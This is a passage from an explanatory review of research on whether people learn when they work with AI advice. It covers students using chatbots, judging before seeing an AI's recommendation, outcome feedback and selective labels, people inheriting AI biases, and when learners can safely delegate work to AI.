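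Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules on that test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15. The later test is more trustworthy on this point because proctors saw no violations and no student reported any.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs and grouped the AI users by what they had asked for. The table shows how many standard deviations each group scored above or below students without AI.

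| Use of the AI | Share of AI users | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay with AI available | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the work, such as explanations | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Having the AI do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had the AI do the work handed in the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. This is a clear example of students performing better without learning more, though it rests on very few people. If about half of the 211 students had access, 9 percent of the users is only six or seven students. Students also chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in the topic.

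Experiments that steer students toward one use or another avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the one in Turkey. In four, pushing students to use the AI as a tutor instead of an answer machine raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. It didn't in the remaining two. In one, a specially designed tutor taught students no more than ChatGPT did, and in the other, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam scores.

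### Opening the AI after a struggle

None of those experiments isolates the effect of trying a problem before rather than after getting help. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) came closer in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, which drew on productive failure and varied when students could open a chatbot.

In the study, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image. Each text came with three multiple-choice questions, and students had to answer each one correctly before seeing the next. Some students could use the chatbot throughout and some never could. For the rest, a program decided when to unlock it for each text. The researchers had trained the program on simulated students, rewarding it for granting access after a struggle and penalizing it for granting access too early.

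Afterwards, the students played a group drawing game so they couldn't keep rehearsing what they had read. Then they answered similar questions without AI and said whether they thought each answer was right.

| Result | AI always available | AI unlocked by the program | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the unaided test (out of 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Own answers judged correctly (out of 8) | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
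| Requests to the chatbot | 11.25 | 2.46 | 0 |

Students with timed access scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than those who always had the AI, but no higher than those who never had it. They also hardly used the AI. About 43 percent never sent a request, either because the program never unlocked the chatbot or because they chose not to. So the benefit may have come from using the AI less rather than later. The study of veterinary radiologists has the same problem, because those who judged first almost never changed their answers after seeing the AI's output.

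To separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of requests, the researchers would have needed another group that was limited to the same small number but could make them from the start. Timing also changed what students did before they got help. Those who always had the chatbot sometimes asked it to summarize the text, while those who had to wait had already read it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Everyone in a session got the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so a few unusually attentive groups could have shifted the averages. The experimenter strongly encouraged students to use the AI in any way they found helpful, including pasting in the questions, which may have made constant access look worse than it would be in ordinary study. Sessions lasted 54 minutes on average, so the test measured what students remembered within about an hour.

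Other designs that put the attempt first tend to combine it with something else. Contractor and Reyes describe a math practice platform where Kim and colleagues (2025) let the AI help only after a student had attempted the problem, and only as a tutor. A gain on such a platform could come from the attempt or from the tutoring.

### How AI can both help and harm study

The Turkish and Middlebury results can both be right, because the AI took over different work in each study. A math exam tests the skill that students are supposed to build by solving practice problems, so they miss that practice if a chatbot solves the problems for them. The questions about social media were similar, since the test resembled the questions that students could paste into the chatbot.

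At Middlebury, AI could take over writing the essay, but the tests covered facts and concepts. Students with AI spent the same total time as the others but moved about 5 percent of it from writing to reading and searching. A student who had the chatbot's help with a paragraph on carbon capture could use the time saved to learn how carbon capture works. This fits the generation effect, which improves memory for what a person produces, not for everything around it. Whether it matters that the AI produced something depends on whether the student will later have to produce it.

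Other differences could also explain the results. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers on the tests, so they had a reason to learn during the session. They were older than the Turkish students and mostly asked the AI for explanations.

The Turkish result is atypical. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many studies in this field use specially designed tutors, and their results are a poor guide to what students learn from an ordinary chatbot.

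A radiologist is more like the math students than the essay writers. The software offers her a reading of the scan, which she would have to produce herself if the software went down.

### Judging meals before seeing the AI's choice

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from advice on decisions, including advice that arrives after they have answered. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on a single fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat.

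Every participant saw each of eight such facts three times, in different meals and in a mixed order. The first question on a fact measured what the participant already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned. The AI was always right, though the instructions said it sometimes made mistakes.

For comparison, participants answered questions about some facts without AI help, then were told either only whether they were right or also why. Gajos and Mamykina tested each way of presenting the AI's help in a separate experiment. They counted people as learning if they improved more than they did when told only "correct" or "not quite".

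| What the AI showed | Participants | Better decisions with the AI | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 251 | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation after the person's own answer | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

The failure of the judge-first version is surprising given the research on wrong guesses. Kornell and colleagues had participants guess which word went with "whale" before showing them the answer, "mammal", and guessing wrong helped them remember it. Someone who picks the wrong meal and then reads that avocados are full of fat has done nearly the same thing.

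One reason may be that participants chose between only two meals, so half of all blind guesses would be right, which leaves fewer errors to learn from. Participants also had no confirmation that the AI was right, so they may not have treated its explanation as a correction. But the people who saw only an explanation had the same reason for doubt, and they did learn.

Gajos and Mamykina's own account fits both results better. They think people who get a recommendation can act on it without working through the explanation. Even a participant who has already answered for herself can glance at the recommendation and keep or change her answer. With only an explanation, she has to work out what it implies about the two meals.

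Research on navigation shows a similar pattern. Dey and colleagues compared a map display that had arrows showing when to turn with one that didn't. People found their way equally well with both, but those without arrows learned much more about the route. In a hospital, the equivalent might be software that points out that a round shadow continues as a line on the next image and leaves the radiologist to conclude that it is a vessel.

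This result doesn't show that explanations are safe when the AI makes mistakes, since people who learn from a correct explanation would presumably learn from a false one too. It also doesn't show that withholding the recommendation works better than judging first, because the two designs were tested in separate experiments.

### Explaining why the AI disagrees

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, included both judge-first and concurrent advice in one experiment. They wanted to know whether people learn more from contrastive explanations, which give reasons why the AI's choice is better than a particular alternative.

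Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons pilates suits her. A contrastive one compares pilates with the exercise many people would choose, resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for her flexibility.

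The researchers analyzed 628 people. Each person made 5 decisions alone, then 14 with one kind of support, then 5 more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. People in the judge-first group chose an exercise and then saw the AI's choice compared with theirs.

| Support during the 14 decisions | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| AI's choice with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
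| AI's choice compared with a random one | 54% | 41% |
| Own choice first, then the AI's compared with it | 59% | 43% |
| AI's choice compared with a likely human choice | 58% | 47% |

The test scores are adjusted for how well people did before the advice. People who judged first did reliably better than those with no AI. They scored between the two main concurrent groups, but neither difference was reliable. Each gap was 4 percentage points on a five-question test, or one extra right answer for every five people. The only reliable difference between AI groups was that people learned more from a comparison with a likely human choice than from an ordinary explanation.

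People who worked alone seem to have learned little from 14 attempts with no teaching afterwards. They scored 32 percent at the end, compared with about 30 percent for people who attempted the task without help in earlier trials. Similarly, Kapur's students never found the standard deviation by themselves.

The gains over the no-AI group may be slightly overstated. Buçinca and colleagues dropped people in the AI groups who got fewer than 20 percent right or kept choosing the same exercise, but apparently didn't apply this rule to the group without AI. Removing weak participants from only some groups raises those groups' averages. The exclusions shouldn't affect comparisons among people who had AI.

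Judging first also did not protect people from wrong advice, although cognitive forcing had reduced overreliance in the earlier meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the AI's comparison was more persuasive because it addressed the person's own choice. People who judged first felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw the same kind of comparison before answering. Across the AI groups, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

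It may be hard to teach people while helping them decide. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained software to choose the kind of support for each exercise decision. One version aimed for accurate decisions and another for learning. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy version reliably improved decisions. The learning version taught more than the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

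### What a cleaner test would need

The exercise experiment didn't isolate the effect of judging first, because the content of the explanation changed along with the order. People who answered first saw the AI's choice compared with their own, while the others saw it compared with a popular choice or a random one, or with no comparison. The meal experiments didn't isolate the effect either, because the one with the judge-first procedure had no group that saw the AI's choice at the start.

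To isolate the effect of judging first, researchers would have to give two groups the same cases, AI and explanations, but have only one group answer before seeing the AI's advice. They would then test everyone without the AI days or weeks later. The meal and exercise experiments tested people in the same sitting, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the lasting effects of their explanations.

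An immediate test could miss a benefit that appears later. In Mulligan and Peterson's experiment with word lists, the benefit of producing words appeared only after two days. If judging first works in a similar way, a group that looks no better after 14 decisions might be ahead a month later. An early lead could also shrink, as the Middlebury students' lead appeared to do within a week.

### Finding out what the right answer was

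Because AI advice can be wrong, a radiologist who wants to learn from her first readings may need to find out afterwards what the right answer was.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who had found that people with AI help do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Only 10 of the studies gave any participants outcome feedback. The typical participant came for one session, had no practice and made about 30 decisions without learning which were right.

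Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback. A positive number means that people with AI did better than either people or AI alone.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Only those in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Feedback was associated with a gain of 0.60 when the AI gave explanations, though the interval around this estimate runs from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues think people can use explanations to judge the AI's reliability only if they also find out when it was wrong.

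None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others to receive none. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. Only 24 of the 370 results involve both feedback and explanations. The difference held when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, but they can't rule out features that nobody recorded.

These results also measure how accurate people are when they have the AI, so they don't show whether people's own skill improved. In three studies with detailed enough records, people learned over time to side with the AI when it was the better performer, provided they had useful information. That is valuable, but a radiologist could learn when to trust the software without getting any better at reading scans.

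Feedback might still give judge-first procedures an advantage that the meal and exercise experiments couldn't detect. Suppose a biopsy shows that a supposed nodule was harmless. If the radiologist recorded her own reading before seeing the software's flag, she can compare it with the biopsy and learn that she tends to mistake vessels for nodules. If she recorded only a final reading, she learns that she and the software were both wrong, but not whether the error began with her or the software. Hospitals would have to send her the biopsy results for this to work.

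### Practice that never reaches beginners

Workers have shown the same mix of gains and losses as students. Contractor and Reyes cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. They also cite Autor and colleagues (2026), who studied an AI assistant that drafts text for patent lawyers. After using the assistant, senior lawyers did better work on their own, but junior lawyers didn't. Perhaps only the seniors knew enough to see what made a draft good, which would fit Bjork and Bjork's condition for desirable difficulties.

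All of these experimenters gave people a task and observed how they did it. At work, AI can also change who gets the task. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026 about this change in software engineering. Six were engineers with at least six years of experience, and the eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started work.

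Most of the senior engineers said they now use AI for work they would once have given to beginners, such as fixing small bugs and writing routine code. One, at a startup, said his company had let many junior engineers go with no effect on its output. Another, at a large company, said beginners there did much the same work as before and learned much the same from it, now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programs at large companies may protect beginners' work, though they call this tentative.

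All eight juniors said they could now get good results at university without struggling as they used to. One got the same grade in two related courses, but thought he had learned far more in the one where he did the work himself. In the other, he thought he had mainly become better at using GPT. He had tried to do his assignments alone, but gave up because classmates who used AI were getting nearly perfect scores.

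Interviews are good for learning how people understand a change and for finding causes that an experimenter might not think to test, such as pressure from classmates' grades. They can't show how common these experiences are, especially when the researchers recruited people through their own networks. Yu and Moon didn't test anyone's skill. They treat the student's two courses as nearly a controlled comparison, but that comparison relies on one person's memory of two different courses. The physics students at Harvard misjudged how much they had learned even from classes they had just left.

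The interviews suggest a limit on how much any judge-first procedure can help beginners. Software can make a trainee radiologist read each scan before she sees the AI's flags, but only for the scans she gets. If a hospital lets senior radiologists and the AI handle the simple scans, she will have fewer first readings and fewer mistakes to learn from.

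## Where the comparison with education fails

Even a trainee radiologist who reads many scans may not learn from her mistakes the way Kapur's students did. They failed at a problem he had designed for them to learn from, and a teacher then explained the right method. Most people who use AI advice have neither a problem designed for learning nor a teacher.

| What makes attempting first work | In a productive failure lesson | In a decision with AI advice |
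|---|---|---|
| The correction is true | The teacher knows the right method | The advice is right most of the time |
| Someone explains why the attempt fell short | The teacher compares the students' solutions with the right one | The software shows its own answer, sometimes with reasons |
| The problem is within reach and worth failing | A designer picks it | Cases arrive as they come |
| A wrong attempt costs little | Nobody grades it | It may become the final decision |
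| The payoff comes on later problems | Students use the concept for years | The decision in hand matters most |

Real classrooms don't always meet these conditions either. The teaching built on the students' own attempts in only 45 percent of the comparisons that Sinha and Kapur pooled.

### One wrong answer in two settings

Suppose a group of students lets the rises in Arwen's yearly goals cancel the falls and concludes that he is perfectly consistent. The teacher shows them the mistake and uses it to explain why the formula squares each deviation. The students don't have to wonder whether she is right, so they can concentrate on understanding her explanation.

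A radiologist who records a blood vessel as a lung nodule before seeing the software's marks is less likely to be corrected than a student who gets a problem wrong. If the software leaves the spot unmarked, she may look again and recognize the vessel, or she may keep her answer, since people often discount advice. If the software has marked the same spot, she will probably think that both she and the software have found a nodule.

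The hypothetical radiologist who was right 70 percent of the time corrected 135 of her 300 wrong first answers. A teacher would have corrected nearly all of them. In 30 of the cases that stayed wrong, the AI had made the same mistake. To her, those 30 looked the same as the 630 cases in which she and the AI agreed and were both right.

AI advice can also lead people to give up right answers, as the same radiologist did 21 times. A teacher who knows the subject rarely talks students out of correct solutions, so students do best to accept everything she tells them. The radiologist has to decide each time whether the advice is right, and classroom experiments don't test that skill.

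### What the teacher and the lesson add

A typical decision aid doesn't show users where their reasoning went wrong. The software in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment came closer to a teacher's reply because it compared its choice with the one the person had just made, but people didn't reliably learn more this way than by seeing the AI's choice at once. Explanations are also risky when the answer may be wrong. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) notes that a correct step-by-step explanation helps students, but an incorrect one makes the error more persuasive.

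Kapur designed the striker problem so that students' obvious first ideas would fail in an instructive way, whereas a radiologist's cases aren't chosen for what she could learn by misreading them. People in the word-pair experiments nearly always guessed wrong and saw the answer seconds later. An experienced radiologist who is right 95 percent of the time makes one mistake in every 20 first readings, and she doesn't know which one it is. First readings may well keep her in practice, but they give her few failures to learn from.

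A student's failed solution is also harmless because it is discarded after the lesson. A first reading is equally harmless if the radiologist treats it as a draft, but the veterinary radiologists hardly ever revised theirs.

Education and medicine also differ in who is harmed by a mistake and who benefits from it. A student who spends two class periods failing benefits from it herself later. In a hospital, any lost accuracy harms today's patients, while the benefit goes to the radiologist's later patients. Suppose judging first lowered her accuracy by one point this year and raised her unaided accuracy by three points next year. A teacher would accept that trade at once, because students' early errors hurt nobody. A hospital would have to consider how often she will read without the AI, and whether greater skill would help her catch its mistakes when she reads with it.

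### When nobody learns the outcome

Outcome feedback could provide some of what a teacher provides. If the radiologist found out what every shadow turned out to be, it would matter much less that the advice is sometimes wrong. But results often arrive late or not at all, and in many jobs the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome.

As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, a bank that refuses a loan never observes whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never observes whether he would have missed his court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they chose to investigate.

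The problem limits what a loan officer can learn from disagreeing with an AI, even if she records her own judgment first.

| Officer's first answer | AI's advice | Final decision | What she finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Refuse | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Nothing |

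A loan officer who disagrees with an AI's advice learns who was right only if the applicant gets a loan. If she refuses too many people and stands by her refusals, she never gets evidence that those refusals were wrong. Suppose she approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 default, and refuses 400, of whom 300 would have repaid. Her records show that 95 percent of her loans were good, but she was right about only 670 of the 1,000 applicants. She will hear about only 30 of her 330 mistakes. All 30 are loans she shouldn't have made, so her experience can teach her to be more cautious but never less. If committing to a first answer makes her stick to it, judging before she sees the AI's advice would add to the refusals that nobody checks.

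The AI may not help here, because it often learns from the same records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem. The bank wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant repays (Y = 1) given what the bank knows about her (X). A model trained on past loans estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a person approved the loan. If officers have always refused people who recently changed jobs, the records hold no outcomes for such people. The AI then has to extrapolate from other borrowers, and it can't learn from the records that the refusals were a mistake.

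Differences between officers offer a partial remedy. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one officer may refuse an applicant whom another would have approved. The outcomes of the lenient officer's loans give some idea of what would have happened to the strict officer's refusals, especially if files are assigned at random. The strict officer learns from this only if someone does the analysis and tells her the results.

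Radiologists have a milder version of the problem. If a radiologist reports a shadow, the patient may get another scan or a biopsy. If she dismisses it, the patient usually gets no further tests unless they come back ill. So she is likely to hear about her false alarms sooner than about the tumors she missed.

Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and timely and they have information that predicts the outcome. Noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. They also cite a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only 6 of which gave feedback on outcomes. In most of these experiments, as with the loan officer's refusals, people did not find out whether they were right, as students in a lesson usually would.

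More time with an AI doesn't seem to make up for missing feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to assistants that differed in how helpful they were. When participants got feedback after each conversation, their reliance on the different assistants diverged over time. In a second experiment with the same materials and procedure but no feedback, reliance did not change systematically with any of the assistants. Because these were separate experiments, other differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

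*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also gave no feedback and found no learning overall. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the outcomes people are trying to predict.) It had no group that received feedback, so it can't show whether feedback would have helped. It suggests telling people how good both their starting belief and the AI's recommendation were. That requires a record of the starting belief, which a judge-first procedure provides.

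### People who learn the AI's mistakes

An AI's errors can affect more than the decision it advises on. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells did. A simulated AI labeled each sample "positive" or "negative" next to the image. It labeled 50 of the 60 samples correctly, but it was always wrong about those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

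These trap samples weren't very hard. In the first experiment, with 169 students, people working alone misjudged fewer than 1 in 10, while people with the AI misjudged about 2 in 10. In the second, with 199 people recruited online, the error rates were 6 percent without the AI and 35 percent with it. The researchers then turned the AI off and gave everyone 25 more samples. People who had used it still misjudged 18 percent of the trap samples, compared with 5 percent for people who had never had it.

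The error also spread to samples the AI had never labeled. Some of the new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of 5 of these in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 for the others.

The third experiment is the most relevant to judging before seeing AI advice. Half of its 197 participants judged 40 samples with the AI and then 40 alone, and the other half did the reverse. Vicente and Matute expected that working alone first would protect people from the AI's errors, but it didn't. People who worked alone first misjudged 7 percent of the trap samples alone and 37 percent with the AI, the same rate as those who started with it. When those who started with the AI went on to work alone, their rate fell only to 33 percent, a drop that could be chance. About 81 percent of participants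 said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

The experiment shows that people can know how to do a task, practice it 40 times, and still follow an AI into errors they wouldn't have made alone. It doesn't test judging first, because participants saw the label and the sample together.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to pay close attention again once the AI is off, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. If the problem were only attention, errors should have faded during the unaided phase, but in the third experiment they didn't. The spread to samples with no right answer also fits a new rule better. On this account, participants learned from the AI's labels as students learn from a teacher's labeled examples.

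People may learn errors less easily from one another than from AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* includes a comparison without AI. Participants saw another person's judgement of whether each of 100 groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then judged new groups alone. The bias toward "sad" did not grow, but it was small to begin with, so there was little for them to copy.

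Vicente and Matute's experiments show an effect over minutes, because the unaided phase came straight after the aided one, though they say biased advice can influence people in the long term. Scores also varied so much that the averages probably combine some people who nearly always copied the AI with others who rarely did. The disease was invented, so no participant had experience with it, and the results might apply better to trainees than to experienced radiologists, who might absorb less from a faulty AI.

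### Warning people beforehand

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test whether a warning helps. In the first experiment, some students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were right, and some read neither. In the other two experiments, some people read that AI can reduce human error but can also be biased and wrong, and others read only the part about reducing error. The table shows how often each group misjudged the trap samples. For the second experiment, it averages the results for two versions of the AI, one that missed the disease and one that raised false alarms.

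| Experiment | What people read | AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20 percent wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80 percent right | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

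People who got a warning made fewer errors every time, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the two ways of stating the AI's accuracy didn't produce reliably different results, and no groups differed reliably once the AI was off. The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings. In the third, the warning barely helped while the AI was on. Afterwards, people who had been warned did not do reliably worse than people who never had the AI, while people who hadn't been warned did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, and the warned group's error rate was still more than twice that of people who never had the AI (15 versus 6 percent).

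Another result from the first experiment suggests why a warning is a poor substitute for a correction. Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate most accurately (22 percent, when the true figure was 17), yet they copied its errors most. People who know roughly how often an AI is wrong still don't know which of its answers are wrong, whereas a teacher points out the particular mistake.

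These experiments also couldn't measure the harm a warning does when it makes people reject good advice. The AI's correct advice concerned samples that people judged almost perfectly by themselves, so they lost nothing by ignoring it. When an AI knows more than its user, a warning is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes, and the same is true of judging first. Vicente and Matute also note this risk, citing work by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less willing to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias.

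### Constructing before delegating

The comparison with education is strongest for people who are still learning. Osano proposes two principles for university mathematics. The first, "construct before you delegate", is that students should build the knowledge they need to understand and check a kind of work before they routinely hand it to an AI. The second, "let verification set the ceiling", is that they should delegate only what they can check themselves. Osano argues that people often learn to check such work by doing it, so a student who delegates too early may never be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Osano adds that feedback has to follow the attempt, as in productive failure.

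How much a student needs to know to check an AI's answer depends on the kind of check. One of Osano's examples uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. If an AI reports that (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, a student can multiply it by the matrix and get (2 − 1, 1 − 2), which is (1, −1) again. The eigenvalue is therefore 1, and the AI is wrong. This check takes seconds, and the student doesn't need to be able to find the eigenvectors herself.

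The other example has no such shortcut. A lake can support a limited stock of fish, K, and a small stock grows at a rate r. In the usual model, the stock grows by at most rK/4 a year, when it is at half of K, and this is the largest yearly catch it can sustain. If K is 10,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, an AI might correctly calculate a catch of 1,000 tonnes. But if the true growth rate is 0.36, the stock can never grow by more than 900 tonnes a year, and a steady catch of 1,000 will eventually wipe it out. A student can see this danger only by understanding the model well enough to question its inputs.

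An obvious objection is that calculators were also expected to ruin students' grasp of numbers, and largely didn't. Osano replies that students still learned the basics first, and that a calculator couldn't do the harder work of setting up a problem or proving a result. Generative AI attempts all of it, and sounds equally confident when it is wrong. The distinction is fair, but Osano acknowledges that the proposal has not been empirically validated, and that the need to construct first may turn out to be a product of how universities have taught mathematics. Bastani and colleagues' Turkish experiment, which Osano cites, shows that answers on demand can harm learning, but not how much students have to construct before they can safely delegate.

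The idea of a ceiling also applies to decisions. A radiologist who doubts an AI flag can sometimes check the next image to see whether the round shadow continues as a line, as a vessel would. When she can do this, the advice doesn't always have to be right, because she can check it herself. The loan officer has no comparable way to check a prediction that someone will repay.

A trainee whose supervisor reviews every scan comes closest to Kapur's students. The supervisor corrects her reading, explains what misled her, can pick out cases worth discussing, and signs the report, so the trainee's first answer doesn't decide anyone's treatment. She also has a whole career to use what she learns. This works less well if the supervisor reads with the same AI. Vicente and Matute's participants carried the AI's errors into their own judgments, and a supervisor who did the same could pass those errors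 on to the trainee as corrections.

### Which settings meet the conditions

The entries in this table are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Setting | True correction | Explanation | Well-chosen problem | Cheap mistakes | Later payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee whose cases someone checks | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Expert with fast feedback | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
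| Expert without feedback | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| One-off user | No | No | No | No | No |

A weather forecaster is an expert who gets fast feedback. Her forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so unlike the loan officer, she learns the outcome of every case within a day. The outcome can show that she was wrong but not why. If she recorded her forecast before seeing the AI's, though, she can at least tell whose error it was.

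An expert who gets no feedback still gets practice from judging first, which may keep her skill from fading. But she can't find out whether her habits are good or bad, and some of the bad ones may have come from the AI. Many people get feedback on only some of their cases. A loan officer eventually learns whether the loans she approved were repaid, but never whether the ones she refused would have been, and a radiologist gets feedback on the patients who have biopsies. It therefore makes more sense to sort cases by whether they bring feedback than to sort professions.

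Someone who asks a chatbot which of two mortgages to take may not face the same choice again for decades. She has no later problems where a failed first attempt could help her, and perhaps no one to tell her that it failed. Making her answer first is therefore justified only if it improves this one decision. Since she knows little about mortgages, her first answer is likely to be weak, and becoming attached to it could easily do her more harm than good.
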